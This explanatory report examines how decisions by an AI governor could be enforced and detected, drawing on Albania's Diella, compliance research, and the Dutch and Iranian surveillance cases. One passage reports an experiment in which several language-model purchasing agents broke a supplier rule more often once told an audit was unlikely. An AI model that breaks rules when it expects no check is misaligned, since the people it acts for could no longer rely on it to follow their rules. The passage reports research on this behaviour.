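# How an AI's Governing Decisions Would Be Enforced on People, and When Compliance Would Come to Depend on the AI

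## What it would mean for an AI to govern, and what enforcement adds

Government by artificial intelligence would mean that an AI system, instead of a person or an assembly, makes decisions that people have to follow. No AI system governs a state today. Some officials take advice from such systems, and Albania has given one the title of minister, but most of the rest is conjecture. Much of the debate concerns whether an AI would decide well. A separate question is who or what would make people comply when they do not want to, and whether anyone could still prevent that enforcement.

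In this report, an AI governor is an AI system whose decisions bind people, whether by law or in practice. A mandate is a decision by the AI governor that people must follow. An enforcement channel is the route by which a mandate takes effect on someone who would not follow it unprompted.

The words "or in practice" cover software that has considerable power over people without any legal title. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the name "Algorithmic City" for the network of social relations that run through computer systems. It includes social media, search engines and the software that monitors the performance of Amazon's warehouse workers. Those workers have to take account of the software even though nobody elected or appointed it. Lazar thinks such power can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority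 to use it (whether an AI could itself have that authority is discussed later).

Governing, on Lazar's account, has three stages: settling norms, putting them into practice, and enforcing them. This report uses one invented example throughout. A city of one million households is in a drought, and an AI sets a daily limit on the water each household may use. Settling the norm means using reservoir levels and the weather forecast to choose a figure, say 300 litres. Putting it into practice means turning that figure into allowances, notices and meter settings, with a larger allowance for a family of eight or a patient on home dialysis. Enforcing it means dealing with a household that has read the notice and exceeds its limit anyway, for example by filling a swimming pool.

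Without the third stage, enforcement, a limit can fail even when most people accept it, and the burden falls on those who comply. If each of the city's million households keeps to 300 litres a day, the city uses 300 million litres. If one household in twenty uses 900 litres instead, those 50,000 households add 30 million litres, and the city exceeds its limit by a tenth. To bring the total back down, the other 950,000 households would have to live on about 268 litres each, and they may well wonder why they should.

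Enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose the AI has the family of eight on record as a couple, so their water limit is too low. While the limit is only a published figure, the family can ignore it. Once it is enforced, the error restricts how much water they can use.

To get people to keep to the limit, the city could send inspectors, add a surcharge to the bill, fit a valve that closes at 300 litres, use machines to shut off or guard the supply by force, or try to persuade people that the limit is right. Lazar separates the means of governing power, which is the technology or practice used (a law, an algorithm, a parent's instruction), from its modality, which is how that means works on people, for instance by nudging, coercing or pre-empting them. The distinction is useful here because the same water meter can be used to send a polite reminder, charge a fine or close a valve.

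### Three degrees of authority

An AI can have more or less say over the decision itself. At the lowest degree it advises officials, as when the water utility's engineers read its recommendation, compare it with their own estimates and choose a limit. At the middle degree the AI makes the decision, but the decision has no effect until a person signs it. At the highest degree the decision takes effect directly, so if the AI settles on 300 litres at midnight, the new limit applies from one minute past.

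The middle degree is ambiguous because a signature can reflect careful review or none. A director who signs a single limit for the whole city each day can read the reasoning, call a hydrologist and send the figure back. If the AI instead set a separate limit for each of one million households, signing them at ten seconds apiece would take the director nearly four months of work around the clock. In practice the director would sign them as a batch, and the AI would have the highest degree of authority despite the human signature.

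These degrees describe who decides, but they do not determine how the decision is enforced. Where an AI only advises, automatic valves may still impose the engineers' choice on every household at once, without exception. An AI with direct authority may have only a few dozen inspectors to enforce its decisions, and they can ignore violations.

### Diella, a minister without a ministry

Albania offers the best-known case of an AI with a governing title, and it shows that an AI's title and its actual power can differ greatly. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state. Its main task would be to assess each tender submission independently and objectively, according to Akin Gump's *Albania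 Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's briefing. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Had this happened as announced, Diella would have been close to an AI governor in one field, since a company that loses a tender has to accept the result.

Diella could not legally be a minister because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, as TechBriefly (2025) noted in calling the appointment symbolic. The presidential decrees of September 2025 made the Prime Minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Diella's address to parliament, which Semini (2025) reported for the Associated Press, also described a modest role: "I am not here to replace people but to help them."

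Diella's work since then has been mostly clerical. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that a month after the appointment it was still greeting portal visitors with simple answers. A year on, Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, described the procurement role as still in development. The assistant now does more. Version 4.0 takes requests in ordinary language, opens the right service and helps to prepare the document. A video message reproduced in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* put its use at about 20,000 interactions a day and described the transformation of procurement as a task still ahead. Diella has also helped to issue more than 160,000 documents with an electronic seal. Those documents have legal uses, but a citizen who asks for a certificate and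 gets one is not under a mandate, so there is nothing to enforce.

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. The court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The judges held that the provisions addressed one person, the Prime Minister, and laid down no general rule that they could review. They also held that the deputies had no standing to raise a dispute over the powers of state bodies. The majority found that the conditions a minister has to meet do not apply to an AI program, according to the decision as quoted by the news agency ATSH in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). On this reasoning, Diella did not have to meet those conditions because it was not a minister.

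The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, a tool for processing procurement data faster. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports the court's wider reasoning that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law assign to officials, and that responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the body or official who holds the power. This puts Diella at the lowest of the three degrees of authority.

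Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that the court should have examined the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. The dissent has a point about the title, but the majority's reading matches what Diella does. The decrees remain in force, so Albania still has a "virtual minister" that, according to its Constitutional Court, exercises no public power.

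The court has settled in principle that the competent official answers for Diella's decisions. Yet Pérez reported in September 2026 that no named person was legally responsible. The principle identifies only an office, while a losing bidder would want to know who is responsible. Nobody has had to name that person yet because Diella's procurement role is still unfinished.

### Four questions for every channel

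The Albanian case was easy to judge because so little power had moved to the AI. With a working enforcement channel, it will be harder to tell whether compliance still depends on people or has come to depend on the AI. There is no standard test for this. This report uses four questions of its own, listed below, and another author might divide the issue differently.

Refusal depends on whether a person who stands between the decision and its effect can stop it. In the drought, an inspector who finds a newborn in the house can choose not to serve the notice. If the AI enforces the limit directly by controlling a valve in the pipe, nobody is in a position to do that. The person must also be able to refuse in practice. A director who has to give a million signatures can't make real use of the legal right to refuse, because the director has no way of knowing when to use it.

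Withdrawal concerns whether human institutions could keep the water limit in place, or change it, if someone switched the AI off. They could if the utility's engineers can still read the gauges and work out a figure. Diella passes this test easily, since Albanians would presumably go back to finding the forms on e-Albania themselves. The Constitutional Court similarly wanted institutions to be able to suspend any AI in public administration where there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its data. But the power to suspend an AI gives a city little control if the service stops too, because the city can then only choose between the AI's limit and no limit.

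The third question, contest, is whether those affected can challenge the measure before it takes effect or soon after. The Albanian deputies received their answer about thirteen months after the decrees, and the court never ruled on the substance of their complaint. The actor Anila Bisha, who had agreed to lend her face and voice to the portal's assistant but not to a minister, also sued. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that a Tirana court declined to suspend Diella but let the main case go on. A slow case over an avatar does limited harm, but the family of eight with the wrong allowance needs a reply the same day from someone who can change the amount.

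Independent belief is the least tangible of the four. People may obey the water limit because they think it is rightful (the next section covers why people obey rules), and that belief is independent if it rests on evidence the AI does not control. People could form such a belief by looking at the mud at the edge of the reservoir and reading what university hydrologists say about it. If the only figures came from an app that the AI runs, they might believe the same thing and be right, but they would have no way to find out if they were wrong. Rama's case for Diella has been that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. An Albanian's belief in that claim would be independent if they waited for published tender records and checked, but not if they accepted it on trust.

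The answers to the four questions do not add up to a score. If a valve's manual override is locked in an office that closes at five, the valve does badly on contest but may still do well on withdrawal. A "no" to one question is often tolerable if the answer to another is a firm "yes". For example, a fine may be issued automatically, but the person fined can have it cancelled within the day. The case to worry about is a "no" to all four questions.

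### The AI and whoever controls it

Even then, people may depend on somebody who controls the AI rather than on the AI itself. Lazar writes in a footnote that a relation between a person and a bot has so far been reducible to relations between people, namely those who use the bot and those who design, deploy or steer it. Lazar adds that generative AI may change this in future but has not done so yet.

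Diella fits the pattern. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Prime Minister answers for its operation. The agency is itself under investigation over rigged tenders, though that does not prove guilt, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026), a summary of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. If Diella did come to judge tenders, bidders would depend on the people who configure and maintain it, and the claim that a machine takes no bribes would be irrelevant. "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot," one observer joked, according to a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

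The two kinds of dependence can feel identical to the household in the drought, because the tap runs dry either way, but they call for different remedies. If the mayor can change the water limit with a phone call, the mayor is ruling and the AI is the mayor's tool, and voters and courts know roughly how to hold a mayor to account. If no one can change the limit, because the software ignores the instruction or because no one is left who understands the system, removing the mayor would not change it either.

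A case between these two is probably more likely than either. The mayor keeps the legal power to override the AI, but over the years the city has let its hydrologists go, and the AI now supplies the only estimate of how much water is left. The mayor can order 400 litres instead of 300, but never does, because the mayor cannot tell whether the city would then run out of water by August.

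## Why people obey rules, and whether it matters that a machine makes them

Most households in the drought would probably keep to 300 litres, or near it, without a visit from anybody. Social scientists have two main explanations for this obedience. One is deterrence, which means that people expect to lose more by breaking the rule than they would gain. The other is legitimacy, which means that people think whoever made the rule had the right to make it and has treated them fairly. If deterrence were the whole explanation, the city could replace its inspectors with a machine and people would comply just as much, as long as the fine and the chance of getting caught stayed the same. If legitimacy matters too, people might obey less because the rule came from a machine, or they might not care. Researchers have begun to test this.

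### The expected cost of breaking a rule

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence its standard form in 1968. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, sum up the idea: a rational person complies when breaking the rule would cost more, on average, than it would bring in. As a formula, the person complies if

p × F ≥ g

where p is the probability of getting caught, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

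Suppose the city fines households 100 euros and its inspectors catch 2% of violations. The expected cost of a violation is then 2 euros. If smart meters caught 95% of violations, a fine of about 2.10 euros (2 divided by 0.95) would have the same expected cost and, on this account, deter the same people. Under either system, a household that values the extra water at 1.50 euros would comply, and one that values a full swimming pool at 40 euros would not. To stop the second household, the city would need a fine of 2,000 euros with inspectors but only about 42 euros with meters. This is much of the appeal of automated detection, since a government could replace rare, harsh punishments with frequent, mild ones. Detection also makes mistakes, which the next section covers.

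The two fines are equivalent only if people respond to expected cost and nothing else, and the evidence is against that. Becker himself noted that people with experience of the courts thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing decades of later research, found far more consistent evidence that a higher chance of getting caught reduces crime than that longer sentences do. Most of this research is about police and prisons, and much of the work on severity is about making long sentences longer, so applying it to water fines is a stretch. Taken at face value, it suggests that the meters with the small fine would deter more people than the inspectors with the large one.

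How a check is done also matters. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared face-to-face tax audits with the cheaper kind that tax offices conduct by mail. Face-to-face audits generally made people report much more honestly afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes reduced compliance. Becker's formula can explain this only if the two kinds of audit affect people's estimate of p differently. Perhaps they do, since a taxpayer who gets a letter about one line of the return may conclude that nobody read the rest. An AI's checks would usually be more like audits by mail than face-to-face audits.

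### Fair treatment

Most people obey most laws even when they have no reason to expect a check. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that they do so mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate, and that fair treatment leads them to see it that way. This fairness in how an authority makes and applies its decisions, as distinct from whether people like the outcome, is usually called procedural justice. The legal scholar Christoph Engel puts the claim very strongly in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule is how people feel the administration or the courts have treated them or someone close to them. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, however, which can't easily rule out that law-abiding people simply think better of courts and police to begin with.

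Tyler's account predicts that, in the drought, a clerk who listens to the family of eight, explains the rule and still refuses extra water could win more compliance than an automatic refusal without a reason, although the family gets the same 300 litres either way. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, divide belief in an authority into perceptions of fairness, recognition and accountability. They argue that government by AI weakens that belief because its workings are opaque, the public has little part in it, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a decision. They did not measure anyone's beliefs.

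People often seem to obey rules without fear or much belief in the authority. For *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline versions, 55 to 70% followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money. The researchers explain rule-following by four factors: respect for rules as such, outside incentives such as fines, expectations about what other people do and approve of, and concern for others. The University of Amsterdam's press release on the study, *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), concludes that a culture of respect and shared values may work better than deterrence alone.

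Expectations about other people also connect the two accounts. Engel points out that well-meaning citizens become less willing to comply when many people get away with violations, an effect that Engel and Pieter Desmet tested experimentally in 2021. So punishing the owner of the swimming pool may do more to keep the neighbours complying than to change the owner's behaviour.

### When a fine becomes a price

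Punishment can also make people less willing to comply. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Okamoto and colleagues' explanation is that parents saw the fine as a price that bought them permission. Late pickups did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a material incentive displaces the motive that had been making people behave. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have since argued that weak incentives can do this, so the effects of a fine and a social norm don't simply add up.

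This is a problem for the smart meters. Under Becker's formula, the city can cut its fine to 2.10 euros once detection is good enough, but a charge that small looks very much like a price. A household that would have been ashamed to use 900 litres might now feel that it has paid for them. It is not clear how large a fine has to be before people stop treating it as a price, and this probably depends on whether it comes with a reprimand or as a line on the bill.

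Software that buys things on someone's behalf can show a similar pattern. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. A rule required them to use certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as others. When the rule was phrased as a command with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. Seven of the twelve complied less often, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Crowding out is one possible explanation. Another is that the added sentence gave the models enough information to work out that breaking the rule was cheaper. Either way, a city whose residents let such software manage their water use would have to consider how it words its penalties.

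### Having a say and getting results

Political scientists also distinguish two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the people having chosen who decides. Output legitimacy comes from solving the problem, whoever decides. German constitutional law is strict about the input side, as Engel describes it. The state may restrict someone's freedom or property only under a statute, and the official who does it must owe the post to a government that came into office by a decision of parliament. (Some authors add a third source, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the procedure for making and applying rules and is close to Tyler's procedural justice.)

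An AI governor would have a weak claim to legitimacy on the input side. A city council could vote to install it, but voters would not have chosen it as they choose a mayor. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems that write, interpret and administer law to unsettle any theory that bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. Supporters of an AI governor would therefore have to defend it by its output, for example by arguing that the reservoir lasted until the rain came. Rama's promise of corruption-free tenders was this kind of argument.

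Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale tested which kind of legitimacy people want in a laboratory experiment published in 2024. Participants, most of them students, earned a fixed income by doing a tedious task. They were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which would go as a donation to one of ten organisations. The researchers had chosen the ten so that most participants would support some of them but not all. By default, chance picked the recipient. Participants could give up a small part of their income to switch to a system in which they had some influence over the choice. There were three such systems:

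- the organisation with the most votes received all the tax;
- the three most popular organisations received some of it;
- every organisation received a share that grew with its votes.

Participants would pay more for a system that gave them more influence, and they were more honest about their tax when they had it. The researchers also asked them which recipients they expected to be popular. Most believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a vote as a way of getting the money where they wanted it to go. In their terms, people sought input legitimacy as a means to output legitimacy.

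If that is right, an AI governor with a good record might win willing compliance without elections, but the experiment is only weak evidence for this. Participants who valued a vote for its own sake, and also expected to like the result, would have acted the same way. The experiment also didn't offer participants what an AI governor would, a system that picks acceptable recipients without asking them.

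Results are also harder to judge outside a laboratory. Engel notes that voters cannot verify how much influence they have, and that the public often fails to notice good or bad government, so in practice legitimacy is largely a matter of belief and trust. A household that obeys the water limit because it believes the AI manages the reservoir well may have only the AI's word for that. Its belief would then depend on the AI. A later section on persuasion covers how an AI might produce such belief.

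### What people say about decisions by machines

Most research on AI decision-makers measures stated acceptance, meaning whether people who read about a decision say they find it fair or would go along with it. The older findings were mostly unfavourable to machines. In a 2020 German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people consistently regarded fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate, but were more accepting when the AI supported a human decision-maker.

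People seem to find decisions fairer when they are given reasons, whether a person or a machine decides. Henning and Langenbach (2024) found this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, which presented 4,250 participants with three kinds of public decision and varied both the decider and the reasons given. This could favour an AI governor over time, because software can write a separate explanation for each of a million households, which a water office cannot do. Those explanations might be inaccurate, though, and people who find a decision fairer after reading a reason have not necessarily checked it.

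The largest recent study in a working government comes from Senegal. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the tax administration during Dakar's first digital property census, which they used to compare two ways of valuing property for tax. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, so that officials used their own judgement in half of them and an algorithm predicted values in the rest from satellite images and characteristics that officials recorded. The algorithm cut the gap between official and market values by 45%, and a version without officials' input cut it by 56%.

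The officials had also undervalued expensive properties in particular. The effective tax rate was 3.8% for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7% for the most expensive fifth, although the tax code implied 4.4% and 8.6%. The fully automatic version raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%. But the officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest homes.

Knebelmann and colleagues then showed taxpayers a hypothetical bill, varying both the amount and the method of valuation. Whether an official or an algorithm had set the value made no significant difference to people's willingness to pay. People modestly preferred the algorithm when the researchers told them it made the tax more equitable. The result fits the idea that people care about output, but it concerns a technical step, valuing a house, in a tax the state had already imposed. The bill was also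 hypothetical, and the researchers estimate that only about 9% of owners in these areas had been paying the real one.

Software can also raise acceptance without making the decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants in a randomised experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of the other side. Because the system conveyed other people's experiences, this is better evidence that hearing from fellow citizens raises acceptance than that people would obey an AI.

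### What people do when a machine makes the rule

Reported attitudes are an uncertain guide to behaviour. The closest test so far of whether people actually obey a rule set by an AI is *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026). In December 2025 the researchers recruited 977 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. A rule told them to press it only after a sign had changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying the rule cost 1.20 dollars. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

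The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another Prolific user had. In the first group 64.3% obeyed, and in the second 63.9%. To check whether the study was simply too small to detect a difference, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of 6.7 percentage points or more, the smallest they had decided would matter. Participants did feel closer to other Prolific users than to ChatGPT, rating them 5.7 and 3.9 on average on a closeness scale from 1 to 11.

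ChatGPT did as well as the human rule-setter, but that person was an anonymous stranger with no office or mandate, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT would do as well as a mayor. In related work, Suri and other colleagues had found that compliance hardly varied whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. Both groups also met the rule inside a university study, so whatever authority it had may have come from the researchers. It seems safest to conclude that many people follow a harmless rule because it is a rule, and that attributing it to an AI does not put them off. Suri and colleagues suggest that people might react more strongly to who made a rule if it concerned fairness, discrimination or safety.

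Other people's conduct had more effect than the rule's origin. Participants also chose, with money at stake, what they would do if various shares of the others complied. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 44% would follow it if no more than a fifth of the others did, and 66% if more than four fifths did. About 31% would follow it in every case, 22% in none, and another 31% once enough others did. The rest showed no clear pattern. If the city's million households resembled these participants, which is a large assumption, about 310,000 would keep to the water limit whatever their neighbours did, and 220,000 would ignore it unless something stopped them. Most of the remaining households would comply only if enough of their neighbours did.

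People can go along with an answer in front of others without agreeing with it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants resolved moral dilemmas after getting a suggested answer from people, from an AI, or from an AI that explained its reasoning. Their answers differed from the suggestion by an average of 1.56 when the AI gave no explanation, 1.23 when it gave one, and 1.12 when the suggestion came from people, with lower numbers meaning more conformity. The effect of the explanation was large by the usual standard (0.8 standard deviations), and conformity to the explained AI answer did not differ significantly from conformity to people.

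The participants had also written down answers on individual forms. In the group that heard from people, 56% of the spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI explained its answer and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have repeated what the others said while keeping their own opinion on paper, and to have felt little need to pretend with the AI. A human authority may therefore get more outward compliance than an AI, but some people would stop complying in private. The participants were under pressure to conform, though, and nobody had ordered them to do anything.

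None of these experiments involved a penalty, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) did. Laboratory participants saw a random number in private and reported it, and higher reports earned more money. A verification process might then expose a false report, which carried a substantial fine. The researchers varied whether a person or a machine verified the reports, and whether participants knew how the process worked.

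When participants knew how the auditing process worked, they cheated about as much under either auditor. When the process was obscure, they cheated significantly more under the machine, and tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum, with fewer small exaggerations. Earlier experiments by Alain Cohn and colleagues had found more cheating toward machines even without any checks, which they attributed to people caring less about how they look to a machine. The newer result suggests that this matters less once people understand the checks. It also creates a problem for the drought city, which might want to keep its detection method secret so that nobody can dodge it. Secrecy could reduce small violations but increase large ones, such as filling swimming pools.

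Older robot studies give some reason to think that a machine's authority is weakest when it punishes. According to the summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and might not accept that a robot had the authority to punish at all. Cormier and colleagues found that participants doing a tedious task protested more to a robot in charge than to a human. In other robot studies, however, people followed whichever agent held authority, human or not. The robots were small laboratory machines with no legal or official authority behind them, and people's experience with AI has changed a great deal since.

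In the recent experiments, the AI either made a rule that nobody enforced or checked reports under a rule that people had made. An AI governor would both make the rules and check compliance, on matters people care about. These experiments did not measure how a household would respond if an AI set a limit the household thought was wrong, caught it using too much and fined it.

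## How violations would be detected

Before a city can fine a household or close its valve, it has to find out that the household has used too much water. The deterrence formula in the previous section reduced this to one number, the probability of getting caught, but in practice detection takes five steps. A sensor records data. An official or a program links the record to a person, then judges whether that person broke the rule. The authority chooses which suspects to pursue, and the results shape the next round of checks. An error at one step usually carries through to the later ones.

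### From a meter reading to an accusation

Sensors record what is easy to record, which leaves gaps. A smart meter counts the litres that pass through a pipe, but it can't show whether they filled a swimming pool or leaked under the kitchen floor, and it doesn't record water drawn from a household's own well. A camera may miss a face in poor light, and payment records don't include cash.

Linking a violation to a person goes wrong when the name on the record is not that of the person who acted. A water company knows who pays the bill, but that may be a landlord in another city. In Iran, when someone reports a woman in a car without a headscarf, the police text the car's registered owner, regardless of who was driving.

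Even if the reading and the name are right, the judgement can be wrong. The family of eight registered as a couple has a correct meter reading but the wrong limit. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a later section covers, made this kind of mistake by treating a person's yearly income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

A detector often flags more people than the staff can investigate. Officials may then start with whoever is easiest to reach, or a program may rank people by risk score.

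Feedback can then make a bad choice look like a good one. Suppose two districts have 10,000 households each, and 200 households in each exceed the limit. The city believes the northern district is the problem and sends all its inspectors there. They find 150 violators in the north and none in the south, where nobody has checked. Software that learns from these results will rate northern households as riskier and send the inspectors back. The data will not show that the south has just as many violators.

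### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose that 2% of the city's million households exceed the limit on a given day, so 20,000 violate it and 980,000 comply. The detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant households. It therefore flags 19,000 violators and 9,800 compliant households, so about 34% of the accused are innocent. The share is this high because there are 49 compliant households for every violator, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many false accusations.

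If v is the share of households that violate, d the share of violators caught and f the share of compliant households wrongly flagged, the innocent make up this fraction of the accused:

f(1 − v) / [f(1 − v) + dv]

The fraction grows as compliance improves, even though the detector itself gets no worse:

| Households that violate | Violators flagged | Compliant households flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
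|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

Even if every household complied, the detector would flag 10,000 of them a day. An AI governor that mistook these flags for violations might tighten the limit or raise the fines in response to its own measurement error. Residents who knew only the published count would also think that thousands of their neighbours were cheating, which would make them less willing to comply, as the previous section described.

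Each compliant household could expect three or four false accusations a year if the errors were random, but most real errors are not. The detector would flag the family of eight nearly every day until somebody corrected the register, while many other households would never be flagged. Repeated false accusations also weaken deterrence, since a family that gets fined whatever it does has no financial reason to save water.

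A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would clear all but 98 of the 9,800 innocent households and still confirm 18,050 violators. Reading the same faulty meter twice would not do this, but a visit from an inspector who counts the children might. (A later section covers what it costs to correct errors and who pays.)

### Risk scores for benefit claimants in the Netherlands

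In 2005 a Dutch project called Waterproof used household water records to check on people receiving social assistance in 65 municipalities. Investigators compared the water companies' consumption figures with what claimants had said about their living situation, presumably because very low consumption suggested that a claimant lived somewhere else. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, and the investigators moved their record-linking into a closed environment they called the "black box". So if a city in a drought collects daily readings to protect its reservoir, other departments may later ask for them.

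The black box project ended in 2010, and in 2014 the Netherlands gave a legal basis to its successor, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication), which was meant to find fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the minister to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

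A foundation that handled data for the benefit agencies replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the linked files against a risk model. The model assigned points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones. One indicator was a pair of claimants who had registered at different addresses but appeared to live together. If someone's total reached a cut-off, the foundation restored the name and passed the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether the person was worth investigating. If so, the minister sent a risk report to the bodies that had requested it. They had to report what they found so that the inspectorate could adjust the model.

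Analysts looked for false positives before issuing a risk report, and a report could not be the only ground for a penalty. This is more human involvement than many automated systems have. But a report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the people it was about, so they could find out only by asking.

Several civil society groups sued. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it, but ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because the system's workings were secret. The state had refused to disclose the indicators or the model because citizens might then adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself, but the judges said they could not check this. The human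 review did not persuade them either, because how the analysts made their final selection was also secret.

The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that looking harder in those districts would find more irregularities there and so confirm their reputation. This is the same feedback problem as in the two water districts. The court found a risk that the system made links based on poverty or immigrant background, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also held that nobody outside could establish whether the safeguards were enough. The state did not appeal.

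### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The court stopped SyRI because of the harm it might do, but in the same years the Dutch tax administration was seriously harming parents who claimed childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to select applications for staff to check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros.

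Officials often stopped payments to the selected parents while they investigated. If parents lacked documents for even a small part of their costs, the tax administration demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many lost jobs, homes or marriages.

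The algorithm explains only part of this. In one of the best-known cases, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped payments to about 300 of its clients as a group, without evidence against each of them. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts shared the blame. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, reached similar conclusions about Dutch anti-fraud policy in general.

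Human officials had handled the parents' cases, and human judges had heard some of them, but the harm continued for years. The checkers treated a flag as grounds for suspicion, and a strict rule turned small paperwork errors into large debts. A detector with the same error rate would have done much less damage if a flag had led to a phone call instead.

### Dress rules in Iran

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and her death set off mass protests. The UN Human Rights Council then created a fact-finding mission, which has documented how the state monitors women's dress. Iran has never let the mission into the country. The mission relies on interviews, videos, official statements and copies of messages, and its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe".

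People still do much of the detection. In Iran, police officers and state-vetted citizens use a phone app called Nazer to report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle, entering the place, time and number plate. The app flags the vehicle to the police and immediately texts its registered owner a warning that the police will impound it if the owner ignores the message. A September 2024 update extended this to taxis, ambulances and public transport, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The state also flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for uncovered women, and a Tehran university reportedly installed facial recognition at its entrance gate.

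The system later reached pedestrians. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes how several agencies in Isfahan combined surveillance cameras, contactless card readers and devices that imitate phone masts to identify people nearby. One woman received a text in May 2025 telling her that the police had identified her for the fifth time and that she had 48 hours to arrange for her car to be impounded for two weeks. Other messages went to women's fathers and husbands. The messages gave no time, place or evidence, so women had nothing specific to dispute, and some women received one when they were at home and had not been out.

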